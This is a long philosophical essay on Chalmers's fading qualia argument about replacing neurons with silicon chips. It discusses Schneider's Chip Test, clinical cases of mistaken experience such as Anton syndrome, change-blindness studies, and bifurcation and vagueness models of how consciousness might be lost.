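The answer shows that Chalmers is consistent when he relies on a principle about Joe that he doesn't apply to Robot, but it gives the doubter much less reason to believe the principle. The driver whose visual areas are silicon is conscious, because she hears the engine and has a toothache. But being conscious in these respects doesn't help her find out whether she is conscious in another, because neither the sound nor the toothache affects the reply that her visual areas send to her introspection module. If she lost her hearing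 and her toothache went away, she would make the same false judgement about the traffic light.

Chalmers could object that this reasoning assumes silicon visual areas produce no experience, which is the point in dispute. But the doubter is only working out what would follow if they produced none. Someone who suspects that her garden thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees already expects it to be badly wrong in January, so pointing out that error is no objection to her suspicion. Similarly, someone who suspects that silicon has the right effects without the experience already expects a partly silicon person to make mistakes like Joe's.

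Schwitzgebel's conclusion that a neutral reader should be unmoved by the argument is slightly too strong. Some readers may find the accuracy principle convincing in itself and not have noticed that their doubts about silicon conflict with it. Once they notice the conflict through the argument, they may reasonably resolve it in Chalmers's favour. Schwitzgebel also grants that treating everyone in the series alike would be more elegant, though he points out that the doubter already suspects that nature is inelegant here.

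He objects to the argument but not to its conclusion. He thinks the universe probably contains other intelligent species, and that humans are unlikely to happen to be one of the few made of material that can support consciousness. This case for conscious silicon doesn't depend on trusting a partial upload's introspection.

### Schneider's Chip Test

Susan Schneider, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed using introspection during gradual uploading to test whether silicon can support consciousness. She has expressed strong doubts that it can. Nautilus' *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done* quotes her as saying that uploading would be "not … a route to digital immortality but suicide".

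Udell and Schwitzgebel report two reasons for her worry about silicon. First, carbon and silicon differ chemically in ways that matter to life, so they might also differ in ways that matter to consciousness. Second, people do many complicated things without conscious thought. An experienced driver, for example, can change gear while thinking about dinner. Perhaps silicon could, without conscious thought, do everything a brain does.

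In Susan Schneider's Chip Test, doctors temporarily suppress activity in a small part of a person's brain and have a chip take over its function. The person then checks whether any experience is missing. If she notices a loss, such as a blank area in her visual field, she reports it and the doctors stop. Otherwise, they go on to the next part. The technology passes if they replace the whole brain without her noticing any loss.

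In Schneider's test, unlike in Chalmers's thought experiment, the patient's answers could change or stay the same, because Schneider doesn't think that silicon chips could match neurons in every small detail. A chip might do its main job well but interact slightly differently with the surrounding cells, and the patient might notice the result.

Schneider would blame silicon itself only after many failures, since a chip might fail because of a loose connection or a poor design. But she treats success as good evidence that silicon supports consciousness, and Udell and Schwitzgebel dispute that inference.

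Udell and Schwitzgebel ask why anyone who distrusts the finished upload should trust the person answering the doctors' questions during the procedure. Schneider thinks it is safe to trust someone after a single small replacement. She requires each chip to be smaller than any part of the brain that a theory treats as crucial to consciousness, so that experience would disappear a little at a time. But the person who answers after five hundred replacements may already have lost much of her experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel add that going slowly does not guarantee against error, because people sometimes find it easier to slide into a mistake than to make it all at once.

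They use thirst to illustrate the problem. Suppose that one region of the brain normally produces the feeling of thirst, and doctors suppress that region and turn on a chip in its place. When the patient wonders whether she is still thirsty, her introspection module queries the region, and the chip returns a signal very like the one the neurons would have sent. After careful thought, she reports that she is as thirsty as ever, so the chip passes the test even if it produces no feeling.

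Schneider recognizes that someone could deliberately build a "sham" chip to send misleading signals. She thinks this would be difficult and unlikely, and that chips built in good faith would deserve more trust. But a chip could mislead without anyone intending it to. An engineer who wants a patient to keep drinking when her body needs water will design a chip that signals thirst to the rest of the brain. A chip that works properly will therefore tend to pass the test, whether or not it supports experience.

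The suppression is temporary, but the patient would not detect the loss even after the doctors turned her own neurons back on and asked her to compare. While the chip was running, she judged that she was thirsty, and that is what she will remember. When she feels thirst again, she will find that it matches her memory.

How much a pass is worth depends on how often a chip would fail if silicon did not support consciousness. Suppose that chips that support experience pass 95 per cent of the time and fail otherwise because of ordinary faults. If chips that don't support experience also pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass is no evidence at all. But suppose they pass only 60 per cent of the time, because materials that can't produce experience also tend to send slightly wrong signals. A pass then multiplies the odds that silicon supports experience by

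0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.58,

which would raise a doctor's confidence from 50 per cent to about 61 per cent.

The test is thus most useful to someone who thinks that silicon without experience would also function differently. Godfrey-Smith, who expects a silicon brain to work differently from a living one, has more reason to be impressed by a pass than Searle, who expects behaviour to continue without experience. Schneider's worry is closer to Searle's, since she fears that chips could process information at least as well as neurons and still feel nothing. For someone with that worry, the 95 per cent figure is more natural.

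Udell and Schwitzgebel still see some value in the test. A chip might reproduce a patient's outward behaviour while organizing its internal processing quite differently, for example by passing signals only forward where the brain also sends them back. Gradual replacement might reveal such a difference when observing the finished upload would not. Anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on how a brain's parts influence one another could then treat the patient's answers as evidence about how her brain is organized, and use their theory to infer what that implies about her experience.

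### Being convinced and having evidence

After giving the argument about fading, Chalmers predicted that, "at the very least", living among partial uploads would convince most people. This prediction could be true even if the argument fails, because it is about what people would come to believe, and daily contact with friends and relatives who seem entirely normal can be very persuasive.

The consensus would be poor evidence, though, because the friends and relatives would seem just as normal if their experience had faded. Some of the people who were convinced would also be partial uploads, and they would be equally confident whether or not their own experience had faded, so their agreement wouldn't improve the evidence.

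In *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to commentaries on his 2010 article, Chalmers compares the reasons the thought experiment gives us for thinking that non-biological systems can be conscious with our reasons for thinking that other people are. He calls both "nonconclusive".

The comparison with other people is helpful but not exact. A woman thinks her sister is conscious partly because her sister talks and behaves as she does, and partly because they have the same kind of brain. With ordinary people, she never has to decide how much each reason counts. If surgeons replace half her sister's brain, the first reason is as strong as before, but the second is weaker. The woman can go on believing what her sister says about her experience if she thinks behaviour and organization were nearly all that mattered, but if she thinks the living brain mattered too, she should now be less sure, however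 natural it feels to believe her sister.

Her sister's reports would still be useful. If she said the left half of her visual field had gone dark, her doctors would have good reason to look for a faulty chip. If she said everything was fine, they could be more confident that the chips were working as the neurons had. To learn more about her experience, they would need an independent reason to think that working chips also produce experience.

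## What real cases of mistaken experience show

Doctors and psychologists have met many people who were sure of what they could see but were badly wrong. If some of these people were as wrong about their own experience as Joe would be, his case is less strange than Chalmers makes it sound.

A real case helps more the more closely it resembles Joe's. His experience has faded although the shirts haven't changed, and he cannot discover his mistake even if he attends closely and reasons well. So for each real case we need to know whether the person's experience changed or only the scene did, whether they were attentive and reasoning well, and whether they could have discovered their mistake.

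### Patients who deny that they are blind

*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who had collapsed at home. At the stroke unit she was fully alert and had normal strength in her arms and legs, but she walked into objects and was clearly blind. Her pupils still reacted to light, so her eyes and the nerves leading from them did not seem to be at fault. A scan showed that strokes had damaged the visual areas at the back of her brain on both sides. She still claimed she could see the things around her, and when someone asked her about a doctor's tie, she quickly gave a wrong answer.

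Anton syndrome is a rare condition in which brain damage makes people blind but they deny it, often describing things that aren't there. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* reports that some patients make excuses for their mistakes or put themselves in danger to prove that they can see. The paper describes a woman who felt for the cutlery on her tray and accepted help with her meals but would not admit to any trouble with her sight. Towards the end of her hospital stay, she asked a nurse to "light up some candles" because the room felt dark. Maddula and colleagues take the request as a sign that she had begun to perceive some light, though she still blamed the darkness on the room.

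Chalmers accepts that people who deny their blindness probably have no visual experience. If so, the woman's mistake was larger than Joe's, since he experiences a pale version of the shirts he calls bright red.

Doctors do not know why these patients deny their blindness, and Maddula and colleagues give three leading explanations. Gabriel Anton, for whom the syndrome is named, suggested that the damage cuts the visual areas off from the speech areas, which then produce invented answers because they receive no visual information. A second explanation is that a part of the brain that normally monitors visual signals is faulty. The third is that this monitor works but receives false signals from other visual regions and processes them as sight. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favours a version of Anton's idea in which the damage is usually to the fibres connecting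 brain regions.

If the monitor receives false signals, the patient's mistake has the same source as the one in Schwitzgebel's model of introspection, where a healthy module receives a misleading response from the visual areas. But in that case she may also have some visual imagery. She would then be right that she was having a visual experience and wrong only in thinking that it came from her eyes, as a dreamer is. On Anton's own explanation, her speech areas were filling a gap, so what she said about the tie might be poor evidence of what she believed she was experiencing. Patients with Anton syndrome are therefore certainly wrong about their sight, but they may not be wrong about their experience in the way Joe is.

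Chalmers sets such patients aside because they are not fully rational, and his reply fits the woman in the stroke unit. She bumped into objects and needed help to avoid spilling her food, and a person reasoning normally would have concluded that something was wrong with her eyes. Joe never has to ignore such evidence, because he catches every ball that Dave would catch. The woman also had mild dementia and, at first, some difficulty understanding speech. That difficulty went away while the denial continued, and her doctors did not think the dementia cast doubt on the diagnosis. But a patient can have both Anton syndrome and poor judgement, so her case is not a good test of Chalmers's reply.

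A patient who reasoned well about everything else would be a better test. Maddula and colleagues mention a nobleman whom Montaigne described in the sixteenth century, who did not believe he was blind although he had no psychiatric illness or other mental impairment. An anecdote that old is weak evidence. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a more useful case, that of a 57-year-old man. Strokes had left him able to perceive only light, and he did not deny it. Five years later, further strokes blinded him again, and he developed Anton syndrome. This suggests that blindness alone does not lead to denial and that something else must also go wrong, though not necessarily the patient's reasoning as a whole.

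Doctors call any unawareness of one's own disability "anosognosia", and most of what they know about it comes from paralysis. According to *The neurological implications of metacognition*, between 10 and 18 per cent of people whose recent stroke weakened one side of the body are unaware of the weakness, and damage to a small region of the brain can remove this awareness while sparing other mental abilities. A man who thinks he is lifting his paralysed arm is wrong mainly about his arm, so his case differs from Joe's. But he shows that someone can be absurdly wrong about himself without being confused in general.

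Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, traces a related distinction to Joseph Babinski, who introduced the term "anosognosia". Babinski thought that some patients don't know about their condition, while others deny it because denial protects them. Chalmers's reply works well for patients who can't bear the truth, since their wishes distort their beliefs, but less well for those who never received the information.

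Chalmers can still exclude these patients, because a patient with a broken monitor has an impaired mechanism, however well she reasons. This is a fair answer, but it excludes her for a malfunction rather than for irrationality. Chalmers and Block already dispute whether Joe has a malfunction too.

### Losing part of the visual field, or its colour

A stroke that damages the visual areas on one side of the brain can take away half of what a person sees, such as everything to the left of where she is looking. Many patients do not realize it. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* cites three studies of this unawareness. Celesia, Brigell and Vaphiades found that 62 per cent of their patients were unaware of the loss, while Baier and colleagues found 19 per cent. Rowe and colleagues reported that 16 per cent of 479 patients did not complain of it. The last figure may overstate how many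 were unaware, because a patient can know about a problem and not mention it.

Celesia and colleagues usually attribute the unawareness to a failure to discover the loss, and only occasionally to general mental impairment or to severe neglect, in which patients ignore one side of space. Someone could fail to discover the loss because it need not leave a visible gap. People see nothing behind their heads, not even blackness. If the left half of a woman's visual field disappears in the same way, she has to work out what has happened from other evidence, such as repeatedly hitting door frames with her left shoulder.

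So these patients are often rational people who have lost a lot of visual experience and believe they have lost none. That is close to the mistake in Chalmers's 2010 version of the argument, where the partial upload does not believe that anything has changed. It is less like Joe's mistake at the basketball game, because the woman has no experience of a red shirt on her left that she could misjudge. A doctor can also easily correct her mistake by moving a pen in from the left and asking her to say when she first sees it.

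The patient who most resembles Joe had lost his colour vision. *Anosognosia for cerebral achromatopsia* (von Arx, Müri and colleagues, 2010) describes a man with damage to the colour-processing regions on both sides of his brain. Three eye-movement experiments showed that he was severely impaired in using colour in everyday tasks, yet at first he was unaware of any problem. The researchers followed him for two months. As his colour vision improved, he became more aware that it was poor, and colours stopped seeming odd to him only when his colour vision was nearly normal again.

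Surprisingly, he knew least about the loss when it was greatest. Von Arx and colleagues suggest that damage to a single region caused both the loss and his unawareness of it, and that a person may need some working colour vision to experience colour as missing. If they are right, his mistake did not come from bad reasoning. A biological theorist can cite him as a conscious man who sincerely thought nothing was wrong when his experience had lost its colours.

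Chalmers can point out that the man's abilities had declined along with his experience. The man could not have sorted his socks, whereas Joe could sort his perfectly. The man's recovery also fits Chalmers's general view, because the man's colour vision, experience and judgements about that experience all changed together with the organization of his brain.

It is unclear how typical this patient was. Von Arx and colleagues note that people with this condition are commonly said to suffer from it. But according to *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, they rarely complain that their vision has become dull, and doctors usually find the problem during an examination.

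Carota and Calabrese (2013), in *The achromatic 'philosophical zombie', a syndrome of cerebral achromatopsia with color anopsognosia*, report a patient whom strokes had left with lasting cerebral colour blindness. In a computerized test, the patient still recognized colours more often than chance would explain, and was more confident when the answers were better. This suggests that a brain can go on using some information about colour after normal colour vision has gone. Ability and experience seem to have separated in this patient, as they would have to if Joe's experience faded, though on a much smaller scale. Recognizing colours more often than chance is far short of doing everything that Dave can do, and the strokes had changed the organization of the patient's brain.

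### Changes that healthy people miss

Healthy people can also fail to notice large changes in what they are looking at, which psychologists call change blindness. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) describes experiments in which people tried to memorize the details of pictures of natural scenes while watching for changes. The experimenters deleted an object or turned it round while the person's eyes were jumping from one point to another, when they take in very little. People often missed surprisingly large changes, but they did better if the object was near where they were looking or was the one their eyes were about to land on.

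A woman who studies a picture of a kitchen and doesn't notice that the kettle has vanished is wrong about the picture, but she is wrong about her experience only if the kettle was part of it. If she never experienced the kettle, her experience didn't change when it disappeared. Schwitzgebel, who uses change blindness to make the switch between circuits seem less absurd, grants that it involves unnoticed changes in experience only if experience is fairly rich. He adds that people can miss a change even in something they seem to be attending to, such as when a different person takes over a conversation after a brief interruption. But someone can attend closely to what a stranger is asking and hardly attend to his face, and Schwitzgebel admits that it is hard to say what counts as the target of attention here.

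In these experiments, the change happens in an instant. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested a gradual change, which is more like a fading of consciousness. They gave 160 people virtual-reality headsets that surrounded them with filmed scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsal, and told them to look around as they would in real life. The headsets tracked where they looked.

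Each person first saw four ordinary scenes, lasting 20 seconds each. The fifth was in full colour for 7 seconds. Over the next 5 seconds, the computer gradually removed the colour from everything outside a circle around the point where the person was looking, and for the last 8 seconds everything outside the circle was grey. The circle moved with the person's eyes, so whatever they looked at directly was in colour. The experimenters then asked four questions, beginning with whether the person had noticed anything strange and ending with whether the colours had been different. They counted someone as unaware only if the person answered no to all four and, after seeing a demonstration of the effect, confirmed that they had not noticed it before.

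Four groups of 40 people saw colour only inside a circle, which was a different size for each group. When the circle's radius was 32.5 degrees, 83 per cent of people failed to notice the loss of colour. This fell to 65 per cent at 25 degrees and 50 per cent at 17.5 degrees. Even at 10 degrees, which is about 10 centimetres at arm's length, 30 per cent noticed nothing, although more than 95 per cent of their visual field had lost its colour.

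Weak peripheral colour vision can't explain these results. When the experimenters returned people to the same scene and switched the effect on and off, everyone could see the grey surroundings, and they were astonished to have missed them. In a second experiment, 20 people who already knew about the effect watched for it and pressed a button when they saw the colour disappear. They did much better, but on average they still could not reliably detect the loss if it began more than about 37.5 degrees from the centre of their gaze.

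The results could mean that people's experience lost most of its colour without their noticing. They could also mean that people's experience never had much colour away from the centre of vision. In that case their experience didn't change during the test, but people are wrong every day when they think they are experiencing a colourful scene. Cohen and colleagues also mention that the brain may fill in colour from what it already knows about a scene. Someone whose brain did this could have kept experiencing colour when her surroundings were grey. She would have been right that her experience was colourful and mistaken only about the scene.

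It is also possible that people noticed the change and forgot it before anyone asked. Cohen and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the change was so striking and the questions came immediately afterwards, but they accept that this kind of experiment may not be able to rule it out. The study therefore gives good evidence that healthy people miss enormous changes in their surroundings, but weaker evidence that they miss such changes in their experience.

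A small follow-up, *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026), tested whether memory for a place affects what people notice. Twelve people studied five scenes in virtual reality. Six then saw part of a familiar scene before turning their heads towards the neighbouring part, and the other six saw only a grey image before turning. On the last trial, the new view was grey except for a circle in the centre. Those who had seen part of the familiar scene noticed the missing colour on 33 per cent of trials, and the others never did.

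The authors call the difference significant, but it is less impressive than the percentages suggest. If each person had one such trial, two people noticed out of twelve. The probability that both would happen to be in the group with the familiar scene is

6/12 × 5/11 ≈ 0.23,

so a result like this would turn up by luck nearly a quarter of the time. If larger studies confirm it, it will suggest that people notice missing colour partly by comparing what they see with what they expected. Joe's expectations would not help him in this way, because the signals that his brain compares with them are the same as Dave's.

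Joe also differs from the people in both studies in where he is looking. In the 2020 study, the area within 4 degrees of the point of gaze always stayed in full colour, so no one looked straight at a red shirt that had turned grey and thought it still looked red to them.

### Disagreements about how much people experience

Schwitzgebel's main reason for thinking that ordinary people make mistakes as bad as Joe's is an observation rather than an experimental result: people disagree about how much they experience at any one time. Some say that they experience a wide visual field full of detail, along with sounds, the pressure of their clothes and much else, while others say that they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. They disagree, for example, about whether someone reading a novel has a faint experience of her feet in her shoes the whole time, or none until she thinks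 of them.

He does not think that the two groups are merely using words differently, or that their experience really differs that much. If he is right, at least one group is radically wrong about the kind of experience it has had all its life. He argues that if ordinary people can be that wrong about how rich their experience is, it isn't absurd to suppose that a partial upload could be too.

He explains the error by comparing it to the light in a refrigerator. A child who opens the door to check will always find the light on, and may conclude that it never goes out. Whenever the reader asks herself whether she can feel her feet, she finds that she can, but asking may have produced the experience. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener*, adds that she can't catch the experience while it is in the background, because attending to it brings it out of the background.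 Remembering won't help either if people do not store what was in the background a moment ago. He thinks introspection may therefore never settle the question, and he is not confident that other methods will.

The same reply contains an imaginary case that bears on Chalmers's requirement of rationality. The members of Party A think they constantly feel their feet in their shoes, and the members of Party B think they usually don't. Both parties are careful and unbiased and do their best with ordinary human abilities, but only one is right. Schwitzgebel uses the case to argue about when beliefs are justified, but it also describes a large group of healthy, thoughtful people who are mistaken about their experience and may never find out.

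If experience is sparse, we need to explain why it seems so rich. Beatson and colleagues summarize the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer, which is close to the point about the refrigerator. We can get details from any part of a scene by moving our eyes or our attention, so we suppose that we were already experiencing them. Some psychologists similarly think that people are overconfident about the edges of their vision. In one experiment, people judged the tilt of a striped patch away from the centre of their gaze, and they were more confident in their wrong answers when other patches surrounded it than when it was alone. Beatson and colleagues object that the experiment did not compare the edges of vision with the centre, so people might be equally overconfident about both. They suspect that the brain also fills in some of the missing detail, so that part of the richness is real.

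Tim Bayne, a philosopher who defends introspection, argues that mistakes of this sort usually concern general beliefs about experience rather than experience as it happens. He discusses a demonstration that Dennett made popular. A man fixes his eyes on a point straight ahead and slowly brings a playing card in from the side. He expects to recognize it well before it reaches the centre, and is amazed at how close it has to come. He was wrong to believe that he sees a wide area in sharp detail, but while the card is off to the side, he correctly says that he can't make it out. We know that his general belief was false partly because we trust what he says about the card at the time.

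Bayne's distinction fits the colour study well. People were wrong when they answered from memory about a scene they had been exploring, but right when they attended to its edges and said what they saw. By the same distinction, Joe would be unusual, because he misjudges how the shirts look to him while looking straight at them.

The dispute about feet and shoes is harder for Bayne to explain in this way. People cannot directly judge an experience they are not attending to, so both sides have to rely on general beliefs, and one of those beliefs is still badly false. Bayne suggests that the two sides of a similar dispute, over whether thinking has a feel of its own beyond inner speech and mental pictures, may mean different things by "experience". Schwitzgebel has already rejected that explanation for the dispute about richness. Bayne suspects that people are wrong about some matters, such as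 how detailed their mental pictures are, but he sees these as exceptions amid general agreement.

The accuracy principle applies only to experiences that a person attends to, so the dispute about richness isn't strictly a counterexample to it. But the dispute does count against Chalmers's broader statement that no rational being with unimpaired mechanisms could be massively mistaken about its experience, because either Party A or Party B would be mistaken in that way. Chalmers could reasonably reply that the mistake concerns only the faint edges of experience, where nobody should expect to be accurate. But those edges are extensive. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* puts 99 per cent of the visual field outside the small central area where vision is sharpest.

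Bayne also argues for trusting introspection. If we doubt people's reports of their experience when they don't fit what those people can do, we should have more confidence in the reports when they do fit. If a woman says that the green and brown socks look different to her and can then sort them, her sorting gives her report some support. Joe's reports do very well by this standard, because they fit his abilities as well as Dave's reports fit Dave's. A biological theorist will answer, as before, that what works in living brains may fail in a partly silicon one.

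### Mistakes that no one could discover

The most serious objection to comparing Joe with real people is that real people can usually discover their mistakes. Pete, a reader who commented on Schwitzgebel's argument in 2010, pointed out that in change blindness, people miss things they could have noticed. The woman can look back at where the kettle was. But Joe couldn't notice, even in principle, that his experience had faded. Pete found this absurd, by which he meant extremely strange rather than contradictory.

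The contrast is clear for most of the healthy people. Those who missed the loss of colour saw it as soon as someone pointed it out, and a patient who has lost half her visual field can learn this from a simple test. The contrast is less clear in Anton syndrome, where a patient may go on denying her blindness whatever anyone tells her. According to *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke*, this denial can hide how little she sees, which is one reason doctors need brain scans. The doctors can still find out, even if she can't. And if Schwitzgebel is right about feet and shoes, perhaps nobody can find out which party is mistaken. So real people may make mistakes they cannot correct, but not about something in plain view when they are paying full attention and reasoning soundly.

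Schwitzgebel replied to Pete that he saw nothing implausible in a change that no one could detect. He compared the switch between two circuits to brain-in-a-vat stories, which are also designed to hide a change we could ordinarily detect.

A night guard watching a warehouse through a camera might miss a thief because he was looking at his phone, and he could correct that mistake by looking up. If someone had replaced the live picture with last night's recording, he would also miss the thief, and watching more carefully wouldn't help. Yet the second mistake is no harder to believe than the first. How surprising an error is depends on what caused it, and an error that someone can't correct may have a very simple cause.

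This answers the part of Pete's objection that concerns Joe's introspection. But like the comparison with the red tree, it gives no reason to think that experience can fade while every signal in the brain stays the same. The real cases don't give one either. Whenever doctors or psychologists have shown that someone was wrong about their experience, the person either had brain damage or wasn't attending to what they missed.

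Chalmers would expect that pattern, but it is weaker evidence for his view than it seems. Researchers discover these errors when what a person says doesn't match what they can do or what they say later. The woman described the wrong tie, and the people in the headsets changed their minds when they saw the demonstration. Someone like Joe would show no such mismatch, so the lack of reported cases like his is little evidence that he couldn't exist.

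The cases therefore weaken Chalmers's claim that Joe's error is incredible, but they give less support to the idea that silicon would produce it. Rational people can lose large parts of their experience without realizing it, and probably do so after some strokes. Only Joe's case has the combination of features in the last row of the table.

| Case | Did experience change? | Was the person attending? | Was their reasoning sound? | Could they have found out? |
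|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anton syndrome | Probably, though some imagery may remain | Yes, when answering questions about what they see | Often doubtful | Others could; the patient resists the evidence |
| Unnoticed loss of part of the visual field | Yes | Not to the missing part | Usually | Yes, by a simple test |
| Unnoticed loss of colour vision after brain damage | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes, by testing, and one patient became aware as he recovered |
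| Change blindness | Only if the object was part of experience beforehand | Usually not to the object that changed | Yes | Yes, by looking again |
| Loss of colour at the edges of vision | Disputed; the scene certainly changed | Not to the edges | Yes | Yes, by attending to them |
| Dispute about how rich experience is | No; people disagree about their ordinary experience | No, and attending may alter the experience | Yes | Perhaps not |
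| Joe, if consciousness fades | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

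## Whether consciousness could be lost without a faded and mistaken stage

A person who doubts that silicon can feel anything has to accept a case like Joe's only if the series of replacements includes one. If people could go from vivid experience to none without ever being both conscious and badly mistaken, the accuracy principle would give no reason to think that uploads are conscious. Chalmers considers one way this could happen, in which experience vanishes at a single replacement.

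### Why Chalmers rejects sudden disappearance

If consciousness vanished suddenly, nobody would be badly wrong about their current experience. Until the decisive replacement, the schoolteacher would see the street as vividly as she said she did. Afterwards she would be like Robot, with no experience to misjudge. Chalmers therefore needs separate reasons for rejecting sudden disappearance, and he gives several in his 1995 paper.

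One objection to a sudden loss is that any cut-off would be arbitrary. If experience ended when half the brain was silicon, nothing would explain why it ended there and not at a quarter. Chalmers adds that surgeons could replace a single neuron piece by piece. Replacing a few molecules would then take the person from experiencing a bright, noisy basketball game to experiencing nothing at all.

He also thinks that consciousness could disappear suddenly only if the law connecting brains with experience contained a jump, which would make it unlike any known fundamental law. In all of those, he says, one quantity depends continuously on another. For example, moving a magnet slightly further from a nail makes the pull slightly weaker. Chalmers acknowledges that small causes can have large effects, as when one footstep starts an avalanche, but the avalanche builds up from many gradual processes,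 and the snow passes through every speed on its way down. He concludes that such comparisons lead back to fading, because they always include intermediate cases.

His remaining reason is that surgeons could make a whole field of experience disappear and reappear by switching back and forth between a neuron and its chip. This is less absurd than it sounds because, as Mogensen points out, some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. If it does, no one notices the gaps, because no one is conscious during them. Someone whose experience was interrupted in this way would falsely remember it as continuous, but she would never be wrong about what she was experiencing at the time.

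The worry about laws is more serious, and it also comes up in discussions of evolution. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, remarks that it seems dualistic to suppose that experience switched on suddenly while the biology changed smoothly. A sudden start would be easier to accept if the biology itself went through something like a phase transition, as water does when it freezes. But in gradual uploading, each chip sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces, so it is hard to see what would cause such a physical change.

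### A smooth law with a sudden drop

Sebastián and Martínez, in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024), argue that a perfectly smooth law can still produce an abrupt loss. In their imagined case, as Mogensen reports it, H measures how vivid a person's experience is, and L tracks the number of active neurons in the brain. (L must be a rescaled version of that number, since it can be negative.) Over time, H changes according to the equation

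dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

When L is negative, the first term pulls H down towards zero. The second term pushes it up, and the third stops it from growing without limit. H stays where it is when the right-hand side equals zero. This happens when H = 0, and also when L + H² − H⁴ = 0, which gives

H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2.

The plus sign gives a vivid state, and H returns to it after a small disturbance. The minus sign gives a tipping point, and if H drops below it while L is negative, H keeps falling to zero.

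| L | Vivid state | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Below −0.25 | None | None |

Suppose a patient starts at L = 0, and L falls as surgeons replace her neurons. Her vividness declines slowly at first, from 1.00 to 0.85 and then to 0.71, where the vivid state meets the tipping point. If L falls any further, the number under the square root becomes negative, so the vivid state no longer exists and H can settle only at zero. Mathematicians call this a bifurcation, a change in which a tiny adjustment alters the states a system can settle into.

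The model provides an answer to part of Chalmers's objection. In his 1995 paper, he wrote that there is no way to "compound continuity into discontinuity". This is true of H from moment to moment, since it never jumps. But if surgeons stopped at a different point with each of a thousand patients and let every patient's experience settle, some would settle at 0.71 or above and the others at zero, with none in between. *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* treats these settled states as the ones that matter, because a system of this kind spends most of its time near them.

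In the model, the surgeons also could not switch experience off and on by removing a single neuron and putting it back. If they put back the last neuron they had removed, H would remain at zero, because zero is also stable while L is negative. They would have to bring L back to zero or above before a slight disturbance would be enough to restore the patient's experience. At L = −0.10, one patient might therefore have vivid experience while another, who had lost hers and then got some neurons back, had none, even though the two could have the same number of living neurons and behave identically.

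Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness follows such an equation, and say only that we shouldn't assume it doesn't. He also points out that H still passes through every intermediate value as it falls to zero, and that the equation doesn't determine whether the fall would be quick by ordinary standards.

If L drops to −0.26, H takes roughly 24 units of time to fall from 0.71 to 0.1. If a unit is a millisecond, the faded stage is over before the patient can form a judgement about it, but if a unit is a day, she spends more than three weeks in Joe's position, insisting that everything looks vivid while her experience fades. Sebastián and Martínez say that the system "falls off a cliff", but to rule out a case like Joe's they also need the fall to be short.

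One might try to avoid the faded stage by saying that a person is conscious only while H is stable. Mogensen replies that this can't be right if H measures vividness, because any vividness above zero means there is some experience, whether or not H is stable.

His hardest question is what physical quantity could behave like H. Abrupt changes occur in living brains. *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* (Li, Ilina and colleagues, 2025) reports that the brain's electrical activity passes through a tipping point, or bifurcation, as people fall asleep. But this is a change in brain activity, which perfect chips would preserve. To use the model, a biological theorist needs a quantity that responds to the number of living neurons, has its own tipping point, and makes no difference to any signal. The model shows that an abrupt loss is compatible with smooth laws, but it gives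 little reason to expect one, because no one has suggested what that quantity might be.

### Heaps and borderline heaps

Chalmers denies that his argument is a sorites, the puzzle about taking grains from a heap of sand, because he accepts that there may be a continuum between Dave and Robot and objects only to the people in the middle of it. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers doesn't assume each replacement leaves consciousness intact, but notes that in *The Conscious Mind* Chalmers finds it odd that one extra element could make an unconscious system conscious.

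But the comparison with sand raises a different difficulty. As someone removes grains, the heap first gets smaller, and later it becomes unclear whether what remains is a heap. Chalmers pictures Joe as a small heap, a person who definitely has experience but has less of it. Joe could instead be like a few dozen grains, which may not definitely be a heap, so that there would be no definite answer to whether he was conscious at all.

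### A statue turned from bronze to gold

Mogensen develops this possibility using a statue. Admirers of Aristotle put a bronze statue of him on a pedestal, then replace tiny pieces of it with gold, keeping its shape, until the whole statue is gold. At some point, it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, because no fact settles how much bronze a bronze must contain. But it is determinate that there is no bronze of Plato there. The shape has never changed, so if the statue counts as a bronze, it is a bronze of Aristotle.

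He suggests that a biological theorist should describe gradual uploading in the same way. Suppose Dave's experience of the game is a certain pattern of activity in living brain tissue. The chips keep the pattern going, so the patient never changes to a different pattern, such as that of seeing pale pink. Only the amount of the activity that takes place in neurons changes. Halfway through, it may be indeterminate whether the pattern still counts as brain activity. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but determinate that he has no other experience.

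This response relies on the disputed view that indeterminate cases create truth-value gaps, where a sentence is neither true nor false. On one version of this view, called supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. The share of these ways on which the sentence is true can serve as its degree of truth.

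For example, suppose that the acceptable cut-offs for "brain activity" range evenly from 40 to 60 per cent silicon. When 45 per cent of a patient's brain is silicon, three-quarters of the cut-offs still lie ahead of her. The sentence "She has her original experience" is therefore true to degree

(60 − 45) / (60 − 40) = 0.75.

The claim that the person is conscious is true to degree 0.5 at 50 per cent silicon and to degree 0 at 60 per cent. In this sense consciousness declines gradually, but no one in the series has a weaker experience than Dave's.

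There is also no Joe who is conscious and badly mistaken about his experience. On every acceptable way of drawing the line, everyone before it has Dave's vivid experience and reports it correctly, and everyone after it has no experience at all, so the accuracy principle has no exception.

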